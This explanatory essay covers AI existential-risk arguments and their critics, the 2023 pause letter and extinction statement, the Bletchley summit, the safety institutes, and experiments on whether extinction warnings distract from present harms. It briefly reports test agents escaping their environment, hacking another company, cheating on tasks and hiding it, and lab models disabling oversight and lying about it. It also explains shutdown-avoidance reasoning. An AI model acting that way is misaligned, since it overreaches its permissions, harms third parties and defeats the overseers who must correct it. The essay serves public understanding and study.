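# How warnings of AI existential risk affect public debate, and how catastrophic AI risk could be regulated

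## What the warnings say and the terms of the debate

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The worry is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors could far surpass human intelligence. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and other prominent figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, which listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Experts remain divided. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work on neural networks that underlies today's systems.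 Hinton and Bengio now warn of the danger, but according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun is not worried "at all".

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, whether or not the harm is existential. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed two million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. An AI system permanently taking over the institutions people depend on would be existential even if most people lived, because no later generation could undo it. Legislators define catastrophe by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage because they need a test that courts can apply. People who think extinction is a fantasy may still want rules to prevent catastrophes such as the release of an AI-designed pathogen.

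Most warnings concern loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system that acts against their interests. This requires three conditions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review whose advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity.

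### The argument in four steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument in six premises, and philosophers still work from that version. The public warnings rest on a shorter chain:

1. **AI may come to exceed human ability at nearly all intellectual work.** The usual word for such AI is superintelligence. Companies have strong incentives to build it, and AI systems that do AI research themselves could bring it sooner (recursive self-improvement).
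2. **Its goals may differ from the intended ones.** Developers do not write a modern system's goals down line by line. They reward behaviour in training, and the system can learn the wrong lesson. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
3. **Pursuit of most goals favours gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.** Money and computing power help with almost any project, and a machine that someone has switched off completes none. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
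4. **Competition shortens the time for safety work.** Companies and states expect a lasting advantage from being early, so they are tempted to skimp on safeguards that cost money or months.

If all four hold, somebody may deploy a system that resists correction before anybody knows how to prevent it. Carlsmith assigned rough probabilities to the six premises and estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99%, LeCun puts it at effectively zero, and some company staff have named figures above 10% for the next decade. These are personal judgements, since there is no record of past cases to calculate from.

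### Where the sceptics part company

Some sceptics reject the first step of the argument for existential risk. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term". By Jordan's account, Hinton believes that engineers can reproduce the brain's methods in silicon, copy the result at will and reach superintelligence by pooling what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of those steps credible. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who take a milder line, regard AI as a "normal" technology like electricity and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to them, disputing among other things that AI progress has strict speed limits and that advanced AI will spread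 slowly.

AI's current abilities bear on this quarrel. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could reliably finish some programming jobs of about half an hour, but that long autonomous operation was beyond them. That judgement was out of date by late 2026, when the strongest systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and did a growing share of the research at the companies that built them. In July it emerged that agents under test at OpenAI had escaped their isolated environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. None of this is superintelligence, but it refutes the older reply that machines cannot act for long without a human at hand. LeCun himself now makes exceptions for mathematics and software development. 박 (2026), in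 *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report, has him saying in Seoul in October that in other areas AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge. He added that progress comes gradually and in many fields, which rules out the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine.

LeCun also rejects the second step, about goals. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini about the Hugging Face affair, blaming leaky, badly designed test environments. Jordan agrees that the fault was bad engineering. They may well be right about that, but a system that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted is close to what the second step describes. Some of the agents had also cheated on their tasks and tried to hide it.

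The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more searching objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He grants that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, meaning that they will have some goals people don't want them to have, even if the goal is only a little too much fondness for green tea. But the argument requires far worse misalignment, in which a system would accept disempowering humanity to achieve its goals. Thorstad doubts that training will produce such a system, since language models understand moral instructions rather well. To check, he used a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would do this, and it refused for the right reasons.

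This is thin evidence, because the refusal shows that the model could give the right answer, not how a system behaves when it has a task and the means to pursue it. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about it when confronted. Those tests were also contrived, and Bengio and colleagues call the deceptions relatively simple.

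Thorstad's main target is the third step, instrumental convergence, which he splits into three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help an agent reach most goals.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Only the last claim supports the warnings, and it does not follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too.

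Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between states, where shutdown is a single dead end and staying switched on leaves many states within reach. If the agent's values are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, most shufflings put the best outcome somewhere other than shutdown, so most such agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the dead end with "Dreamland", a vast network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting possible values is a poor way to learn which values training would actually produce.

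The third step is therefore unproved, but not refuted. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise interprets Thorstad's earlier work as finding a lack of support for the claim, and concedes that no satisfactory general proof of it exists. Demanding a proof may be too strict, since policymakers act on risks that are far from proven. The open question is how likely the informal argument is to be right.

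The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts more of the chain of argument but doubts the steps near its end. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) expects superintelligence eventually, but does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon. Even if they had that motive, he writes, nobody has explained with any sophistication how it would lead to the death of every human being. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) is meant to answer this "but how?" question. It sorts scenarios by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. The classification shows where prevention would have to work, but does not estimate how likely any of the routes is.

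Few sceptics deny the fourth step, the race, though Jordan comes close, since he thinks Silicon Valley exaggerates the Chinese threat and that China is more measured. Others accept the race but dispute what it is about. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, follows the critics Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff in calling existential risk an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that such talk draws concern away from the harms AI causes today. Marcus makes a related claim, that a decade of doom talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Both claims are about how warnings affect their audience, so they could be correct even if the danger is real, and rejecting them does not show that the danger is real.

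Evidence could in principle narrow much of this disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. It paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions on existential risk and identified the premises where each pair first diverged. About 40% of these premises were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether a failure could be repaired. Podcast guests don't represent the general public, however, and a debate that starts out about forecasts can harden into one about identity.

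### The 2025 survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put nine statements about AI risk to 111 people with graduate training, published papers or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation.

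Field's headline figure is that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the detailed results give 77%). In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least about a fifth agreed with both statements. The headline figure is therefore easy to overinterpret, since it includes many who think the risks are exaggerated.

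The other much-quoted figure is the 21% of respondents who knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field found that people who knew the safety literature were more worried, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated is weak, at −0.23, and the causation could as easily run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. The survey also tested the explanation on a small scale by having respondents read a short passage, either a warning about technology or an ordinary news article, and then rate the statements again. Their views barely changed, which doesn't support the explanation, though reading for a few minutes is much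 less than knowing the field.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about one in ten replied. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Only 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme in which Field also took part. The survey is therefore decent evidence that certain opinions tended to occur together among respondents, but poor evidence of how common each opinion is among all AI experts. It also predates the events of 2026.

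### Concern, salience and five ways to regulate

Surveys of the general public raise a further difficulty, because concern about an issue differs from its salience. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked, and salience is how important they rank the issue against others. Many people may say they worry that AI could end humanity, but the same people may name prices or health care as the most important problem facing their country. A warning can raise one measure without changing the other. Politicians have reason to watch both, because voters who worry about AI but would never change their vote over it put little pressure on anyone.

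Five instruments recur in the proposals for regulating catastrophic AI risk:

- **Disclosure:** developers must publish, or report to an authority, how they assess severe risks and what goes wrong.
- **Independent testing:** someone other than the developer examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour.
- **Licensing:** nobody may train or release a model of a given kind until an authority approves.
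- **Liability:** developers must pay for harm that their models cause.
- **Pacing or prohibition:** the law limits how fast AI capabilities may grow, or forbids the development of some systems altogether.

A person's choice among these policies need not depend on whether they believe AI will cause extinction. Somebody who agrees with LeCun that competent engineers would have prevented the Hugging Face hack has a good reason to favour testing and liability. A ban on superintelligence is much harder to defend without the first step of the argument, because it presupposes that somebody could build superintelligence. Liability is less useful against extinction itself, because it deters companies through the threat of lawsuits, and nobody would be left to sue.

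## The 2023 open letters and the case for telling the public

In January 2015 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI researchers signed an open letter asking for more research on how to keep AI beneficial and under human control. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, wrote it mainly for other researchers and took care not to sound alarmist. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter for a general audience, and two months later another organisation published a one-sentence statement for the same audience.

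### What the two texts asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to it quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. FLI also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research.

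The request was narrower than many people remember. FLI did not ask for a halt to all AI research, or for companies to withdraw products they already sold. The letter's questions about propaganda and lost jobs came before those about nonhuman minds and loss of control, and extinction was not its main subject.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consulted Bengio and Stuart Russell on the letter's text, while other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Within nine days, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and the count is now 31,810. The letter leaked early and some people maliciously added other people's names, so FLI had to tighten its checks.

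David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, proposed a different format, a single sentence that people could sign even if they disagreed about almost everything else. The Center for AI Safety published the resulting *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its signatories called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

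Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that nobody from the leadership of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, signed the statement. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

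The organisers of both texts wanted above all to make the subject respectable. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, FLI's president, said that many people were anxious about AI but feared "being branded Luddite scaremongers". He wanted to make them feel safe discussing it, and never expected an immediate pause. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, the Center wanted to bring existential risk into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice without seeming extreme. That spring the subject was still outside it. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) recounts that when a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing.

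### Consent to a shared risk

The simplest reason for telling the public about existential risk is that people exposed to a grave danger have a claim to know about it and to have a say in whether to accept it. Doctors have a similar duty to tell patients that an operation might kill them, even when it probably won't. If the company staff who put the chance of a catastrophe above 10% are right, they are exposing billions of people to that risk without their consent. FLI made the point in democratic terms, writing that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

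The comparison with medicine is imperfect because each patient can refuse an operation. If each of eight billion people could veto a technology, nobody could introduce anything that put others at risk. Consent to a shared risk therefore has to be collective, through elections and laws, and voters can't give it if they have never heard of the risk.

It is harder to say how credible a danger must be before anyone has a duty to tell the public about it. If LeCun is right, telling people that AI may exterminate them misinforms them. But the public may still have a right to know what experts think, including that they disagree. The Center's statement does badly by this standard, since it gives no probability and mentions no dissent. Rishi Sunak did better in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he quoted the statement in full, added that some experts think the danger will never materialise,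 and told people not to lose sleep over it. The duty to inform the public is clearest for the companies, since they create the risk and know the most about their own systems.

### Voters and lobbyists

Another argument for going public is that voters' attention can weaken the power of lobbyists. Elected officials respond to public opinion on issues that voters care about, but the organised interests that follow every draft of a bill tend to get their way on other issues. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper called this "quiet politics" in a 2011 book on the rules for corporate takeovers, where he argued that managers usually win while the subject is obscure and lose much of their advantage once voters start to care about it. Tegmark hoped for the same shift in AI, telling Albergotti that there would be safety standards if politicians listened to their voters instead of the lobbyists.

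Public concern about AI in 2023 was not enough to bring about a pause. The Center's press release cited a survey, taken before the statement appeared, in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. In September Tegmark cited another in which two-thirds wanted some kind of pause. One possible reason none followed is that AI safety has public support but isn't a priority, as Noah Wilson argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

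That may have changed. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Holly Elmore, who organises the protest group PauseAI US, recalls that safety experts in Berkeley used to tell her that people supported a pause in polls but did not treat it as a priority. She claims Americans now rank the danger of AI above abortion and guns. She is a campaigner, and such rankings depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. Even if she is right, the letters can't be the only cause, because people have also had three more years of using AI and reading about its failures.

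Public attention also makes politicians act, but it doesn't determine what they do. When politicians start drafting rules, companies still have more lawyers than anyone else, and some critics suspect that company leaders signed the statement to shape those rules (regulatory capture). The argument therefore supports telling people about the policy choices as well as the danger, which FLI did, at least in outline, but the Center did not.

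### What signatures prove

A researcher might worry about AI, know several colleagues who worry too, and still keep quiet because none of them knows who else would speak up. A public list of names can end that silence by creating common knowledge, where everybody knows a fact and knows that the others know it. The Center gave this as a purpose of its statement. Jean-Pierre's response fits the idea, because when reporters asked her about the statement, she answered soberly that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be dealt with first. But the White House had also summoned the heads of AI companies in early May, so the statement was not the only thing that had changed.

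For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not believe the apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one signatory had not read the whole letter. Those who responded had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and many were more worried about disinformation, fraud or the power of a few companies. The sample is small and leans towards the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the two interviewers studied, but it is enough to show that a signature on the pause letter was poor evidence of a belief in extinction.

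The one-sentence statement mostly solved this problem, since someone who thought extinction was a fantasy would be unlikely to sign a sentence about it. But the statement was so short that it left out how likely extinction is and what anyone should do about it, so both Altman and people who wanted to close OpenAI could sign it.

Public claims also attract criticism, and open debate can expose weak arguments, as it did with the proposed six-month pause. Some people who took extinction seriously thought the pause was a bad idea. They pointed out that companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might not delay them at all. They also argued that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so developers could make a larger jump when training resumed. FLI conceded in its answers to critics that the necessary coordination would take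 longer than six months, and defended the pause as a way to build political will. By September, Anthony Aguirre, who organised the letter, was speaking of "slowing down" AI, which Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called a subtle reframing of the original goal.

The debate about extinction itself has been less productive. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio describes numerous debates since he went public, many of them with LeCun, and says he learned a lot about the range of views. He and LeCun still disagree. The statement also gave critics little to examine, because it contains a conclusion and a list of eminent people who accept it, but no argument. To test the reasoning, critics had to turn to longer works such as Carlsmith's, as Thorstad has done.

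### False alarms, fatalism and party politics

People who warn of a disaster that does not happen may lose their audience for the next warning. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) makes this complaint, saying that three years after the pause letter "humans are still around" and most "doomers" have retreated to warning about jobs.

This is a weak argument about the risk itself. Suppose the chance of extinction were 10% per decade, spread evenly. The chance of surviving any three years would then be 0.9 to the power of 0.3, or about 97%, compared with 100% if the risk were zero. Survival from 2023 to 2026 therefore barely favours one view over the other, and it favours neither if the danger begins only with systems that nobody has built yet. The warnings have also continued. FLI's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has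 gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

The complaint is stronger as a point about how people react, since few of them do this calculation. The influence of those who warn does seem to rise and fall with the news about AI. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* credits them with influence over the Biden administration's policy, then describes how talk of an AI bubble put them on the defensive. Giving dates makes the problem worse. The pause letter gave none, but in 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that company leaders and researchers now expected machines to match people in a year or two, a forecast that anybody could soon check.

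The investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the company Inflection AI, thought the pause letter had already damaged its organisers' credibility with AI developers. He told Axios that they were "virtue signaling" and that it hurt their cause. But Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, had signed the extinction statement in May, along with executives from most of the large AI companies. Developers were evidently still willing to warn about AI risk after the pause letter, though signing one sentence is much easier than stopping work for six months.

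Warning people that a superhuman machine may kill them could also make them fatalistic. Tegmark complained of "a disturbing defeatism" in the same interview, but he blamed it on the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, which people can leave out of their warnings. FLI reminded readers that society had held back from human cloning and from altering inherited genes, and that scientists in the 1970s had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until they agreed on safety rules. The two-thirds who wanted a pause were hardly fatalistic either.

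Events in the United States give some support to the worry that AI risk will become a partisan issue. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results with the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But warnings don't have to divide the parties. In Britain, a Conservative government set up an institute to test AI models, and a Labour government has kept it and increased its funding. The American reversal may also have had more to do with a general dislike of regulation, and of Biden's orders in particular, than with any view about extinction.

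### Did the warnings create the builders?

The objection with the best historical evidence is that talk of AI's immense power attracts people who want to build it. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later released in a lawsuit, he told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They founded OpenAI with others in December, eleven months after Musk had signed the open letter on keeping AI safe. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of extinction by AI, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI and with helping DeepMind get funding, though he may have been teasing, which makes this weaker evidence than the email.

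Anthropic's history is similar. Researchers who had left OpenAI founded it in 2021, with safety as its stated purpose. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its first large round of investment, and Fortune (2023) names him as a co-founder of FLI. He had therefore helped to fund one of the companies that FLI, in its open letter, asked to pause.

The risk arguments clearly contributed to both foundings, but how much they sped up AI is harder to say. Google already owned DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the design that underlies modern language models in 2017, so somebody would probably have built such systems without OpenAI. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the commercial race, which might otherwise have started years later. So the early warnings may have done real harm by the standards of the people who gave them. Defenders of Anthropic and OpenAI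 reply that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people who take the danger seriously should be among those building it. That argument depends on such companies behaving better than the competitors they provoke.

This history counts mostly against warning the few people who can build the technology. Altman and Musk learned about superintelligence without a public campaign. Voters, who might have asked for rules, heard little about it until 2023, when the race had already begun. Struckman and Kupiec recall that, before the pause letter appeared, a member of Google's management had declared a "Code Red" over ChatGPT and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that "a race starts today". Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in the month he signed that letter, but he already knew that AI was powerful.

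The letter also did not visibly slow anyone down. One signatory, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and that he thought they had slowed a little. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) concluded in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up".

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with governments, which may see a technology powerful enough to endanger humanity as one their country must have. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the extinction statement to the European Parliament and minutes later offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers. Sunak also followed his warning with nearly a billion pounds for a supercomputer. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended building AI as capable as people through a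 programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

But China had already announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and politicians want economic growth with or without warnings of extinction. Tegmark replies that no government gains from a system that nobody can control. He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party is terrified of being overthrown by a Chinese company that builds a superintelligence, and that lobbyists exaggerate the rivalry to derail regulation. If he is right, governments that race misunderstand the danger, which is a reason for warnings to explain how people could lose control of AI as well as how powerful it could become. His argument works only if governments accept that they might lose control, and many may hear only the part about power.

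### From the letters to Bletchley

Supporters of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credit the letter with wide influence. FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Tegmark mentions the hearings in the US Senate, and Aguirre lists Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Union's AI Act among the steps of the following year. But ChatGPT had also become enormously popular at the time, and in early May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger.

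The claim is weakest for the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, almost two years before the pause letter. It is more plausible for the hearings. Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 alongside Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, and two more signatories, Bengio and Russell, testified in July. The senators would surely have wanted to question the maker of ChatGPT without the letter, but it showed them which experts to invite and made their questions sound less eccentric.

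The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May to discuss risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". This was the first time he had publicly acknowledged such a threat, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI*. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. The extinction statement came out six days after the meeting, so it can't have caused the acknowledgement or the funding. The pause letter might have helped, but so might three chief executives talking to Sunak in person.

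The statement gave politicians a sentence to quote. In October, Sunak said that leaders had to take the risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers were warning of them. This is about as direct as evidence of political influence gets, though a leader can also quote experts to support something he already wanted to do.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text with the European Union. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintended, and names problems of control among the causes. It does not use the word "extinction". The countries promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies,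 but accepted no binding limits. This fell short of the moratorium FLI had asked for, but the two leading AI powers had formally recognised that the subject was serious.

Sunak's proposal for an international panel of experts to report on the science of AI, modeled on the climate panel, was the part of that agenda that lasted. Bengio has led the resulting *International AI Safety Report*. The summits moved away from that agenda. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the final declaration.

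### The safety institutes by 2026

Sunak also announced the world's first AI Safety Institute in his October speech. He argued that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", so the government would test new models itself. He declined to rush regulation, saying that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. The United States announced its own institute at the time of the summit.

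Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary complained of regulation under the guise of national security. Both new names dropped the word "safety", which the campaigners of 2023 had worked to popularise, but the institutes continued their testing.

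Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence statement, spent six months helping to set up the British institute and left in early 2024, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*. He now considers human extinction more likely than not unless governments change course.

The institute's main weakness is that it has depended on companies to give it access to their models. Google DeepMind did not give it access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. *One year of PauseAI UK* recounts that the company did so for Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after members of Parliament had signed a public letter of complaint. Public pressure may have helped, but a testing body with the legal power to require access would not have needed it.

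The government promised the institute another £120 million after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were involved in security incidents during tests in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but considers its position delicate as calls for regulation grow. The institute is Britain's best-known response to FLI's 2023 call for regulators, but its website still described it as a research organisation within the science ministry on 30 November 2026, when it published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

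## Experiments on what hearing about existential risk does to people

Nobody can isolate the effect of the spring 2023 open letters from public opinion afterwards, because so much else happened in AI at the time. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by showing a warning to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. The drawback is that participants usually read the warning alone at a screen, for pay, and answer questions about it minutes later.

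### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a philosopher's reply, notes that the *Washington Post* took a similar line a week later. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention. Four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* suggested this might happen because people and institutions have limited attention and copy each other in deciding where to direct it. That is plausible, but neither side offered much evidence at first.

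Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether hearing about existential risk distracts people from the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 on 10,800 people from the online survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

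Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. In February, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential harms, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

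The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, because testing dozens of them will produce a few apparent effects by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
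| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Ratings of present harms mostly stayed the same or rose a little. But in the May experiment, readers of the existential headlines thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. The adjusted P value was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis, and it didn't recur in the larger June sample. However,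 half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June experiment doesn't rule out an effect confined to Britain.

The June experiment is informative despite its high P values. The unadjusted P value for impact was 0.45, which together with the estimate implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. A fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely, and the result for likelihood is similar. If five alarming headlines distract Americans from present harms at all, the effect is very small.

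The title of the article is still a little stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as mixed. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Gilardi said there that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes, which also needs qualifying. Participants considered existential harms less likely than present ones but rated the impact of both about the same, and people may still want protection against a risk they think is unlikely.

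The larger difficulty is that Buolamwini was talking about funders and legislators, while Hoes and Gilardi studied individual readers. A newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about biased software, and its readers never learn what they missed. The experiments could not detect that kind of loss by comparing participants with a control group that had read nothing. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also unlike years of news coverage.

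### Attention, money and laws after spring 2023

Two funding commitments made after spring 2023 suggest that warnings about extinction did not draw money away from work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms.

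Legislators also continued to address AI's present harms. Members of the US Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes in the months after the extinction statement, and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. The Bletchley summit fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with matters related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers replied that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

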